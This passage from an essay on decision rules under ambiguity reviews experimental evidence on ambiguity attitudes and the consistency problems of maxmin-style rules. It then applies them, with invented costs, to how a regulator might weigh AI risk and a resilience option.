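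The calculation assumes that she maximises expected utility when she knows the chances, that α and ε are the same for every event, and that the doubtful share of probability could all go to any one event. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If her credal set instead contained every prior that gives no single event more than 75%, each event would range from 0 to 75% and each pair from 25% to 100%, and an α of 0.6 would produce the same matching probabilities of 30% and 55%. Her answers therefore fit strong caution with a range of 25% to 50% for each event, or mild caution with a much wider range. The Hurwicz rule raised the same difficulty in separating caution from belief, and the model resolves it by assuming a shape for the set.

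Insensitivity may also arise without a set of priors. In an experiment, Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure made people more insensitive but no more ambiguity averse. They interpret this as an increase in perceived ambiguity. But a deadline gives no information about the event, and the same result would appear if people had too little time to think and answered closer to 50%.

### Unlikely gains

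The American survey also included boxes with balls of ten colours. In one question a single colour won the prize, and in another any of the other nine did. The table shows the answers of 2,991 people and the credal ranges that the fitted model assigns to an average respondent.

| Reference chance of winning | Average matching probability | Preferred the known box | Preferred the unknown box | Credal range in the model |
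|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 19% | 60% | 6% to 46% |
| 50% | 48% | 52% | 38% | 30% to 70% |
| 90% | 71% | 58% | 30% | 54% to 94% |

Most people preferred the known box when they were likely to win and the unknown box when they were not. Dimmock and colleagues estimate an α of 0.56 and a degree of doubt of 40%, and a person with these values can show both preferences. When one colour in ten wins, the unknown box could hold far more than 10 winning balls but cannot hold many fewer, so the credal range extends much further above 10% than below it. She therefore treats the bet as a 24% chance of winning, even though she gives slightly more weight to the worst case. If the range were symmetric around 10%, she would prefer the known box, as she does at 50%.

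Dimmock and colleagues cite other, similar estimates of α: 0.52 for a small sample of students, 0.56 for Chinese investors and 0.61 for 64 students who bet on the returns of an unknown stock.

These figures may not extend to very unlikely events. *Belief hedges* recommends using events with probabilities between 5% and 95%, because people's answers become irregular outside that range. *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, a study of very unlikely events, adds that somebody who seems to neglect a rare event may really believe it is impossible. It therefore compares people's matching probabilities with one another rather than with an assumed right answer. In the tournament on extinction from AI, both median forecasts were below 5%.

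### Losses

The regulator's options mostly involve costs, so results for losses matter more to her than those for prizes. When Dimmock and colleagues asked people to imagine losing $15 if a purple ball came out, 40% preferred the unknown box and 34% the known one. The estimated α for losses was 0.46, which means people gave slightly more weight to the best case than to the worst. This evidence is weaker because it comes from one question about a 50% chance, and nobody stood to lose real money.

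Suppose the regulator shared these average attitudes and had a reference probability of danger of 5%. This extrapolates the estimates to a much less likely loss than the survey asked about. Her credal set would run from 3% to 43%. Proceed costs 100 if the system is dangerous, so she would score it at 0.46 × 43 + 0.54 × 3, or about 21, and would therefore restrict at a cost of 10. An observer would correctly conclude that only a probability of 10% or more could justify her choice, but her own reference probability would be 5%.

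### Share prices and winter temperatures

The newest and most detailed of these studies, *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025), uses real events. It surveyed 2,177 Dutch adults in up to six waves between November 2018 and May 2021. Participants could win €20 by betting on what a €1,000 investment in the Amsterdam stock index would be worth six months later.

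| Value after six months | Average matching probability | Matching probability of the opposite | Frequency, 1999–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above €1,100 | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| Below €950 | 36% | 56% | 28% |
| In between | 56% | 42% | 48% |

If we apply the formulas to these averages, *b* is only 0.07 but *a* is 0.78. But many of the answers contain clear mistakes. In 14% of the relevant comparisons, people gave a higher matching probability to an event (such as "above €1,100") than to a larger event that includes it (such as "€950 or more"). In a typical wave, 55% of people did this at least once. No standard theory of choice allows this. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore fitted a model that treats such answers as errors, and estimated an average *a* of 0.58.

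The correction makes a large difference to the implied credal range. For an event with a reference probability of 1/3, the range is 7% to 85% when *a* is 0.78 and 14% to 72% when *a* is 0.58. The correction barely changes the estimate of α, which is about 0.55 from the raw averages and 0.56 from the model, close to the American figure.

Attitudes are stable over time, but a single measurement estimates them poorly. People's estimates from the first three waves correlate with those from the last three at only 0.25 for aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity. When von Gaudecker and colleagues correct for measurement error, the correlations rise to between 0.95 and 0.98. A researcher could therefore describe a population's attitudes with some confidence, but should not trust one session's estimate of α for a particular official.

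In November 2019 the same people also bet on how warm the coming winter would be compared with the previous five. After correction for error, their aversion carried over fully from shares to temperatures, but their insensitivity carried over less. We would expect this if aversion is a personal taste and insensitivity partly reflects how well someone understands the subject.

People also differ too much for an average to describe them well. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sort them into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One group behaves almost as if it knew the odds, one is averse to ambiguity, one slightly likes it, and the fourth gives answers too erratic to learn much from. The first group has the most education and the riskiest investments. But in the American survey, college graduates were more averse to ambiguity, and perceived more of it, than people with only a high school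 education. Education therefore does not reliably lead people to act on a single prior.

The indices are somewhat related to decisions outside the survey. In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) found that more insensitive people in an earlier Dutch sample were less likely to own shares. Ambiguity aversion predicted not owning shares only among people who saw returns as highly ambiguous, which makes sense because a dislike of ambiguity should not matter to someone who perceives none.

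### Do people follow maxmin?

For a maxmin chooser, the matching probability of an event is the lowest probability she admits for it. Under every prior, the probability that either of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The lowest probability for the pair therefore cannot be less than the sum of the lowest probabilities for each event. The person with matching probabilities of 30% for single events and 55% for pairs fails this test, because 55% is less than 30% plus 30%.

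The Dutch respondents violate this rule by a larger margin. Their average matching probabilities for "above €1,100" and "below €950" add up to 72%, but their average for a bet that pays in either case is only 42%. If everyone in the sample followed maxmin, the averages would also satisfy the rule. Random errors could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since insensitivity remains high after the correction for errors.

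In the American survey, a maxmin chooser who treats the ten colours alike cannot have a matching probability above 10% for any of them, because the ten lowest probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The 60% of people who preferred the unknown box therefore broke the rule. Dimmock and colleagues reject maxmin as a description of the average respondent, along with expected utility and the opposite rule, which uses only the best prior. Some individuals may still follow maxmin, since 19% of people preferred the known box in this question, which in the fitted model requires an α above 0.9.

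### Climate negotiators

Governments may be unlike the public, so Berger and Bosetti took the question to the Paris climate conference of 2015. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, they report interviews with 80 participants from 49 countries, 43 of them negotiators and the rest mostly from campaign groups and universities. Each person compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three others:

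- an urn that was all red or all black, depending on the toss of a fair coin
- an urn that one expert said was all red and another said was all black
- an urn of 100 balls in unknown proportions, as in Ellsberg's experiment.

A correct bet was worth €50, though only one person in 50 played for real money. Between an urn with known proportions and one with unknown proportions, 57.5% preferred the known urn, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the unknown one. Among 189 Italian university students who did the same tasks for smaller prizes, 70.4% preferred the known urn.

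Everyone could choose which colour to bet on. Whatever prior a person has for the unknown urn, one of the colours has a probability of at least 50%, so betting on that colour is at least as good as betting on the known urn. A strict preference for the known urn is therefore inconsistent with every prior. More than half of the policymakers had this preference, so the interval of probabilities implied by their choice is empty.

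Berger and Bosetti used the coin-toss urn to check whether people avoided the unknown urn only because they miscalculated the odds. The coin gives each colour a 50% chance, so anyone who can combine the two stages should be indifferent between this urn and the known one. Of the 46 policymakers who avoided the unknown urn, 22 were indifferent, as were 93 of the 133 students, so their aversion must have some other source. But 34 of those 46 policymakers also avoided the urn that the two experts disagreed about, so disagreement among experts seems to affect people much as missing information does.

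These choices are weak evidence of how the negotiators would act on climate policy. Berger and Bosetti kept the tasks simple because their subjects had about 15 minutes, and they acknowledge that little evidence links such choices to behaviour outside the laboratory. The experiment also offered only prizes, while climate negotiators mostly deal with losses.

### What the results say about how to choose

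Most policymakers avoid ambiguity, but that doesn't show that they should. Maxmin's failure to describe how people choose also doesn't count directly against it as advice, since someone who recommends a rule may hope to change their choices.

The experiments weaken one argument for maxmin, that thoughtful people make Ellsberg's choices and do not regard them as mistakes. Many of the same people prefer the unknown box when they have a 10% chance of winning. A defender of maxmin who relies on their intuitions about Ellsberg's choices needs a reason to dismiss their preference for the unknown box. She could say that this preference is a mistake about likelihoods, but she would then have to show that Ellsberg's choices are not.

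Berger and Bosetti draw on a distinction between objective and subjective rationality that could help her. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. Passing the coin-toss test is some evidence of subjective rationality, because it rules out one error that people would presumably want to correct. But nobody tried to argue the negotiators out of their choices, so we do not know how many would have kept to them.

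The measurements might also matter to a minister who wants policy to reflect public attitudes. She could reasonably give aversion to ambiguity some weight as a taste, as she might aversion to risk. Copying the public's insensitivity to changes in probability is harder to justify. With an *a* of 0.4, a safety measure that cut the probability of danger from 40% to 30% would count as a cut of only 6 percentage points, and the government would spend too little on it. However, if *a* measures the width of a credal set, the same insensitivity may be a sensible response to poor evidence. The minister must decide which interpretation is right before she uses the number, but people's bets are consistent with both.

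## Are implied probabilities beliefs, and must they agree across decisions?

If bets cannot show whether somebody is unsure of the odds or merely cautious, one could respond that a belief is just a disposition to choose in a certain way. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. The statistician Bruno de Finetti later defined a person's probability for an event as the price she considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if she had exactly one prior. On this behaviourist view, a regulator who restricts the system under minimax might seem to believe that danger has a probability of at least 10%, whatever she says.

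The opposing view, mentalism, treats a belief as a state of mind that, together with a person's values and decision rule, helps explain her choices. A mentalist can accept that a prior reproduces the regulator's choice and still regard it as only a way of describing that choice.

### When does a choice reveal a belief?

Behaviourism supports implied probabilities less than it seems to, because it ties belief to how a person would choose in general rather than to a single decision. For instance, the maxmin regulator with a range of 1% to 15% restricts as someone who puts the probability of danger at 15% would, but she refuses bets on danger that this person would accept. A behaviourist who considers all her dispositions must conclude that she has no single probability, but he could attribute a credal set to her instead. According to Hill, many economists do this and take a person's set of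 priors to be whatever set a theorem derives from her preferences.

The mentalist case is clearest when an implied prior changes while the evidence stays the same, as happened when the inspector planned more tests and when the regulator's menu grew. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that economists should call something a belief only if it changes in response to facts and nothing else. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who pointed out that people can sensibly ask an expert for advice on probabilities but not on what their tastes should be.

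The minimax regulator's 10% fails this requirement because she would still restrict if she learned that only 2% of such systems are dangerous. So an implied interval is good evidence of belief when the person would have chosen differently on learning that the odds lay outside it, even if she never states a figure. This test is more demanding than finding a prior that fits, but it still lets an observer infer beliefs from what people do. For instance, if an official calls a risk negligible but keeps paying large sums to avoid it, the observer has reason to doubt her statement.

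In his 2009 reply *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends models of ambiguity without claiming that credal sets are beliefs. He treats the formulas as "convenient mathematical stand-ins" for preferences. This protects the models from the charge that they misdescribe belief, but it also means that we cannot read a credal set recovered from choices as a summary of the evidence.

### Elga's two bets

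Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person must have a single prior, because without one she could turn down free money. He imagines two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. He offers her A and then immediately B. She knows both offers are coming, cares only about money, and doesn't change her opinion of H in between.

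Suppose she admits probabilities of H from 10% to 80%.

| Plan | Result if H is true | Result if H is false | Lowest expected gain | Probabilities of H at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Take only A | −10 | 15 | −5 | 0 to 40% |
| Take only B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 60% to 100% |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40% to 60% |

A maxmin chooser who considers each bet separately refuses both. Refusing A implies that H has a probability of at least 60%, and refusing B implies at most 40%, so no prior fits both refusals. By refusing both, she also gives up a certain gain of 5.

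Elga originally listed maxmin among the rules that permit this. He withdrew the charge in Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, after Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich challenged it. A maxmin chooser who looks ahead knows that if she takes A, she will also want B, because adding B raises her lowest expected gain from −5 to 5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and gain nothing, so she takes both. She misses the gain of 5 when she considers the bets separately, which the rule does not require.

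Her response to B now depends on what she holds. When she holds nothing, she refuses B, as if H had a probability of at most 40%. When she holds A, she takes B, as if that probability were at least 40%. Her credal set is the same in both cases, and she takes B in the second because it protects her against losing on A. An observer who treated each implied interval as her belief would think she had changed her mind about the weather.

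E-admissibility still permits her to refuse both bets. Levi accepts this consequence, and Elga quotes him as saying that the alternative would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's judgments of probability over time. Elga thinks refusing both is plainly irrational, but admits he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. His intuition is hard to resist here because she knows about both offers. It would be much weaker if years separated the bets and she could not have foreseen B.

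Elga considers several ways to require at least one bet without requiring a single prior. One is to use the midpoint of the range, here 45%. He objects that if the evidence is too thin to fix a probability, it is also too thin to fix an exact betting price. Sarah Moss pointed out a worse problem, which Elga acknowledged in his errata. A person who follows the midpoint rule may not bet like anyone with a single prior. Suppose she knows that exactly one of three things will happen but nothing about which, so her probability for each ranges from 0 to 100%, with a midpoint of 50%. She would pay up to 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if the first happens, and the same for the other two. She could then spend 150 on three tickets that are certain to pay 100 in total.

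Another proposal is that acting narrows a person's credal set. After refusing A, she would drop every probability below 60% and so take B. Implied probabilities would then become beliefs, because she would come to hold whatever odds her choice implied. Elga objects that someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. The same objection applies to a regulator who treats her own decision to restrict as a sign of danger.

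She could instead keep her beliefs unchanged and, when she refuses A, plan to take B. Elga replies that when she is offered B, she faces the same gains and losses as someone who was offered only B. If she cares only about money, he sees no reason why her earlier plan should matter. For the same reason, he rejects a rule that judges whole sequences of actions.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established the principle of sequential choice he relies on. Even if Elga is right about his bettor, an agency differs from her because companies and the public rely on what it has announced, so breaking a plan has drawbacks of its own.

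### When news changes a plan

Looking ahead solves the problem of the two bets because no information arrives between them. When information does arrive between decisions, a maxmin chooser may want to abandon her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions, so the probability of drawing red could be anything from zero to two thirds.

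Suppose somebody wins 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she learns this and can then bet on black or red, again for 10. Planning to bet on red amounts to a bet on "red or yellow". She values this at 6.7, because she knows that 80 of the 120 balls would win. Planning to bet on black amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", which she values at only 3.3, because there may be no yellow balls. She therefore plans to bet on red.

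She then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule, the probability of black lies between one third and one. A bet on black is worth 3.3 and a bet on red is worth nothing, so she switches to black. Red had been attractive only in combination with yellow. Her plan implied that red was at least as likely as black if the ball was not yellow, but her later choice implies the opposite.

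Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that every way of handling this reversal leads to behaviour that should embarrass a rational person. Someone who does not foresee the reversal can end up with a dominated result. Suppose she can have an ordinary bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay 1 for the arrangement with the later choice. She pays, because she values her plan at 5.7 after the fee, but then switches to black. This leaves her with 1 less than the free bet would have given her, whichever ball is drawn.

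If she does foresee the reversal, she may pay to avoid the news, as the regulator would have paid to keep the engineer quiet about the coin. She could also stick to her plan by changing how she updates, an approach that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes her beliefs depend on money she has already spent.

In their example, yellow pays nothing unless she first pays a fee, which raises its prize to 10. At a fee of 3, she pays and plans to bet on red, since 6.7 − 3 is more than the 3.3 she could get by not paying and betting on black. At a fee of 4, she bets on black without paying. If she pays 3 and then learns that the ball is not yellow, she can keep to her plan only by discarding every prior that gave red less than a one-in-six chance, which leaves red with a probability between one third and two thirds. If she had not paid and had learned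 the same fact, she would have kept all her priors, and the range would be zero to two thirds.

Siniscalchi replies that a theory can have at most two of three features in full: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, ignoring possibilities that are no longer open, and guaranteeing that people carry out their plans. Someone who has thought about this and knowingly gives one up need not be embarrassed. He thinks Al-Najjar and Weinstein are expressing their own preference for consistency, which others may not share.

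He also denies that such a person dislikes information. Suppose that without news, she can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone, so the best she can do is 3.3. With news, she could collect on yellow and otherwise bet on red, a plan worth 6.7 to her in advance. But she knows that she would switch to black, which lowers the value to 3.3. The information is therefore worth nothing to her only because she can't commit to her plan, which would make it worth 3.3.

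This is a good answer to the charge that she dislikes information as such, but it leaves open why she should need protection from her own later choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes cannot reason away the craving, whereas a person can revise a decision rule she finds unsatisfactory. Siniscalchi replies that the preferences he discusses have already survived such reflection. Whether many people's preferences would survive it is partly an empirical question, and neither side has the evidence to settle it.

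### The price of consistency

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prove that a maxmin chooser avoids these reversals of plan if and only if her credal set is "rectangular" and she updates each prior in it by Bayes' rule. Suppose we take the probability of each possible piece of news from one prior in the set, and the probabilities that would follow each piece of news from any other priors in the set. The set is rectangular if it always contains the prior that combines them.

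The urn example fails this test. One of her priors gives "not yellow" a probability of one third, and another gives black a probability of one third if the ball is not yellow. Combining these two probabilities gives black a probability of one ninth. She knows that black's probability is one third, so the combined prior is not in her set.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, propose adding priors until the set becomes rectangular, and stopping at the smallest set that qualifies. For the urn, the enlarged set has these effects:

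| Bet that pays 10 | Value under the original set | Value under the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Red or yellow | 6.7 | 0 |

She now plans to bet on black from the beginning, so the news doesn't change her mind. But she must allow probabilities of black from 11% to 100%, although she knows that exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black. She also no longer prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Having that preference while preferring black to red is a version of the pattern that maxmin expected utility was designed to allow. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, notes that no set of probabilities that is rectangular for this kind of news can produce this pattern.

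The required set also depends on what she expects to learn. If she were going to learn only whether the ball is black, her original set would already be rectangular. She could therefore have to revise her set when the announcement schedule changes, even with no new evidence about the urn. Halpern and Leung add that Epstein and Schneider's model fixes the sequence of news in advance, whatever the person does. This is a serious limitation for a regulator, who partly determines what she learns by choosing which tests to order.

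Hill's defence of ambiguity aversion depends on which news a person actually expects. In his example, an investor in a drug company may hear that a drug's performance is "not bad", or may hear nothing. If she would prefer one investment after the news and another after silence, her present preference can agree with either without being inconsistent. Only someone who is sure she will learn exactly one item from a fixed list of mutually exclusive results needs a rectangular set of probabilities. The defence is therefore weaker for a regulator who has set the tests herself and knows the possible results of each than for the investor, who does not know what the company will publish.

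### One agency, many decisions

Suppose an agency has two offices that oversee the same AI system, one in hospitals and the other in schools. The system is either safe in both places or dangerous in both. The hospital office follows minimax and pays 30 to prevent a loss of 100, which implies a probability of danger of at least 30%. The schools office estimates that probability at 5% and declines to pay 10 to prevent a loss of 100, which implies a probability of at most 10%.

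| | Total cost if safe | Total cost if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Protect only hospitals | 30 | 130 |
| Protect only schools | 10 | 110 |

Protecting the schools instead would save 20 in either state. If the losses are comparable, the agency can recognize its mistake without estimating the probability of danger. The separating-line argument behind minimax shows more generally that if no prior fits all of an agency's decisions about the same states, some other combination of decisions, or a lottery among combinations, has a lower expected loss in every state.

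Offices can make this kind of mistake even if they share a rule and a credal set. If one office is offered Elga's bet A and another is offered bet B, and each applies maxmin to its own budget, both refuse and the agency forgoes 5. A single bettor can avoid this by looking ahead, but an office cannot if it does not know what the others are deciding. The agency should therefore apply the rule to its combined position where it can. It can also publish in advance how it will respond to a test result, which binds its officials to plans they would otherwise abandon. But this also stops them from responding to news nobody anticipated.

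Many conflicts between implied probabilities are not mistakes. Two offices may face different dangers, one may have had a test result that the other lacked, or their stakes may differ. Suppose a dangerous system would cause a loss of 400 in hospitals because it would also shut down emergency care. The hospital office's decision then implies a probability of at least 7.5%, and both decisions fit any probability from 7.5% to 10%. Moving the protection to schools would raise the total cost in the dangerous state from 130 to 410, so the move would no longer be an improvement in both states.

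Legal duties are harder to assess. Suppose the losses really are 100 in each place, but the law imposes a special duty to protect patients because they cannot avoid the system, whereas schools can switch it off. Moving the protection would still reduce the total cost, but it would shift a possible loss of 100 from schools to patients. The agency can call this an improvement only if it is free to treat those losses as equal.

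In that case, reading the hospital office's 30% as an opinion about danger would be a mistake. The agency could instead use one probability for both offices and ask how much extra weight the duty gives to patients. At 10%, paying 30 is justified only if a loss to patients counts at least three times as much as the same loss to schools, and at 5%, at least six times as much.

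## What odds would a policy on AI chosen by these rules imply?

An agency that wanted to use one probability of danger for both hospitals and schools would need a source for that figure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no available figure for catastrophes caused by AI is good enough for public policy.

Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. She could start from how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. She could deduce the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers do this for large asteroid impacts, partly by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and government. Otherwise, she can only offer her own judgment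 and point to her record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's track record helps us judge their forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score. We calculate that about 100,000 forecasts would be enough if both forecast the same events, and roughly 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. But even that record would be evidence of skill only at forecasting the kind of event tested.

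They object to using such figures in government, not to forecasting. A company may act on a guess, but in their view a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Rawls had a similar reason for discounting poorly supported estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk would mean governments should consider measures as drastic as stopping AI development. A government that accepts this and still refuses to consider a halt acts as if the risk were below 1%, unless it thinks a halt would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably make catastrophe more likely. A reader replied that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would raise it.

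Someone can know that worn brakes make a crash more likely without knowing how likely crashes are, but she needs evidence about the direction of the effect. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the consequences of policy choices as uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

That essay calls a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, in the same category. This fits the regulator's example. But the asteroid shows that a speculative risk can have a useful probability, because astronomers had a good basis for their 2%.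 The problem with AI is that we lack such a basis.

Some replies defend the use of probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they support forecasting milestones such as benchmark results. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a unique event. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object to such probabilities in principle. The earlier reply, that a government bets at some odds even if it states none, is better.

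### Scenarios without odds

Several official reports describe possible futures for AI without choosing among policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* aims to help governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may act on weak evidence and those that wait may act too late. It finds strong evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's description of AI's trajectory as "deeply uncertain".

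The report uses four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues rapidly or accelerates towards human-level ability. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A minister applying minimax regret could use the scenarios as the possible states of the world, but she would have to add the policy options and how bad the outcome of each would be in each scenario.

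The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sets out five scenarios, grouped by whether advances in AI have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. An earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, says that scenarios "are not predictions" and help policymakers find a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions. But an official who picks the policy that works in the most scenarios treats them as equally likely, as in robust satisficing.

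The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* states odds, giving a plateau in AI capabilities a 5% chance, continued progress 50% and accelerated progress 45%. It then lists 19 "no-regret" measures for all three cases and 12 more to prepare for the two faster ones. The odds matter only for those 12. They cover only the speed of progress, so a regulator would still need to know how likely a fast-improving system is to be dangerous.

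Other writers want to apply the methods of deep uncertainty in full. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes a general case for this, and *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using Robust Decision Making to test policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. He recalls how unprepared his circle was for the founding of OpenAI, and wants organisations to be ready for such surprises. Simulations can reveal combinations of events that nobody had considered, but only if somebody has put those events into the model. Mogensen and Thorstad mention an argument that might fill this gap: policies that do well in the futures we can foresee are more likely to avoid catastrophe in those we cannot. They are not sure they endorse this argument, which is itself a claim about likelihood.

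A full application of minimax regret requires extensive modelling. The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 model structures from the published literature, derives candidate policies from them, and calculates each policy's regret across a range of futures. It uses probabilities to average over uncertain parameters within each structure, and applies minimax regret only to the choice among structures. A similar study of AI would need models that estimate the cost of licensing, pauses and open releases in each scenario.

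### A third option

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means improving society's capacity to limit and recover from harm. For example, a government could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Suppose the regulator has resilience as a third option, besides proceeding without new measures and restricting the system. The costs are again invented.

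| | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Resilience | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret selects Resilience, while minimax selects Restrict because its worst-case cost of 10 is the lowest. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected cost of Resilience is 2 + 14*p*. This is lower than Proceed's 100*p* when *p* is above 2/86, or 2.3%, and lower than Restrict's 10 when *p* is below 8/14, or 57%. Choosing Resilience therefore implies a probability of danger between 2.3% and 57%, a wide range that still excludes both a negligible risk and a near-certain catastrophe.

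With the settings used earlier, the other rules also lead to one of these two options:

| Rule | Setting | Choice | Implied probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | none | Restrict | 57% to 100% |
| Minimax regret | none | Resilience | 2.3% to 57% |
| Maxmin expected utility | probabilities from 1% to 15% | Resilience | 2.3% to 57% |
| Hurwicz | 75% weight on the worst result | Restrict | 57% to 100% |
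| Info-gap | estimate of 2%, ceiling of 12 | Restrict | 57% to 100% |
| Info-gap | estimate of 2%, ceiling of 8 | Resilience | 2.3% to 57% |
| Most satisfactory futures | ceiling of 8, even or logarithmic sample | Resilience | 2.3% to 57% |

When the only options were Proceed and Restrict, choosing Restrict implied a probability of danger of at least 10%. With a cheaper precaution also available, it implies at least 57%, so a regulator who follows minimax acts as if danger were more likely than not.

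People who agree on Resilience may disagree greatly about the odds. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but mainly because AI is not a normal technology, so defences must keep up with what adversaries can do. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 3% can support the same spending as someone who puts it at 50%.

### How the costs move the interval

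In the example, Resilience costs 2 to set up and cuts the loss by 86%, from 100 to 14. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probabilities at which Resilience is best | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 2.3% to 57% | Resilience |
| Danger costs 10,000 under Proceed, and Resilience still limits the total to 16 | 0.02% to 57% | Resilience |
| Danger costs 10,000 under Proceed, and Resilience prevents 86% of it | 0.02% to 0.57% | Restrict |
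| Danger costs 100, but Resilience prevents only half of it | 4% to 16% | Restrict |
| Restrict costs 110 if the system is dangerous | 2.3% to 100% | Resilience |
| Resilience pays for itself if the system is safe, and costs 14 if it is dangerous | 0 to 71% | Resilience |

Suppose two observers see a government choose Resilience. Both think it prevents 86% of the loss from a dangerous system, but one puts that loss at 100 and the other at 10,000. The first infers a probability of at least 2.3% and the second infers at most 0.57%, so the two intervals do not overlap.

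The third option, Resilience, also leads the two median forecasters in the extinction tournament to different choices. When the only options were Proceed and Restrict, they agreed at losses of both 100 and 10,000. If Resilience is available and gives 86% protection, then at a loss of 100 the superforecaster should proceed and the AI expert should choose Resilience. At a loss of 10,000, the superforecaster should choose Resilience and the AI expert should restrict.

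Minimax regret gives only weak support for Resilience against the largest catastrophes. If Resilience always prevents 86% of the loss, the rule selects Restrict instead once the loss from a dangerous system would exceed about 129. If that loss would be 10,000, the rule selects Resilience only if it prevents at least 99.8% of it. This assumes that Restrict reliably prevents the whole loss while causing a loss of 10 itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

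By their own test, a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The last row meets this test, and its interval has no lower limit. It still has an upper limit, because restricting is better if danger is likely enough. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether policies should help even if the risk is high. A policy can help at high risk, as Resilience does here, without being the best one available.

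The claim that resilience pays for itself matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor than to people who fear AI more. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist with a 15% probability of doom, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That suggests about 0.015%, although they were commenting on a word, not forecasting. At that probability, a resilience programme with a net cost of 2 in the safe state would not be worth buying even if doom meant a loss of 10,000. It would be worth buying if it also protected hospitals against ordinary criminals and so saved more than it cost.

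Even research uses resources that could go to other risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls better knowledge of how people might lose control of AI "in itself a regulatory safeguard", but it also notes that bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office must divide limited resources among several risks. Research on loss of control may be better than no research but worse than spending the same money on, say, cybersecurity. The better choice depends partly on how likely each danger is.

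### Three proposals

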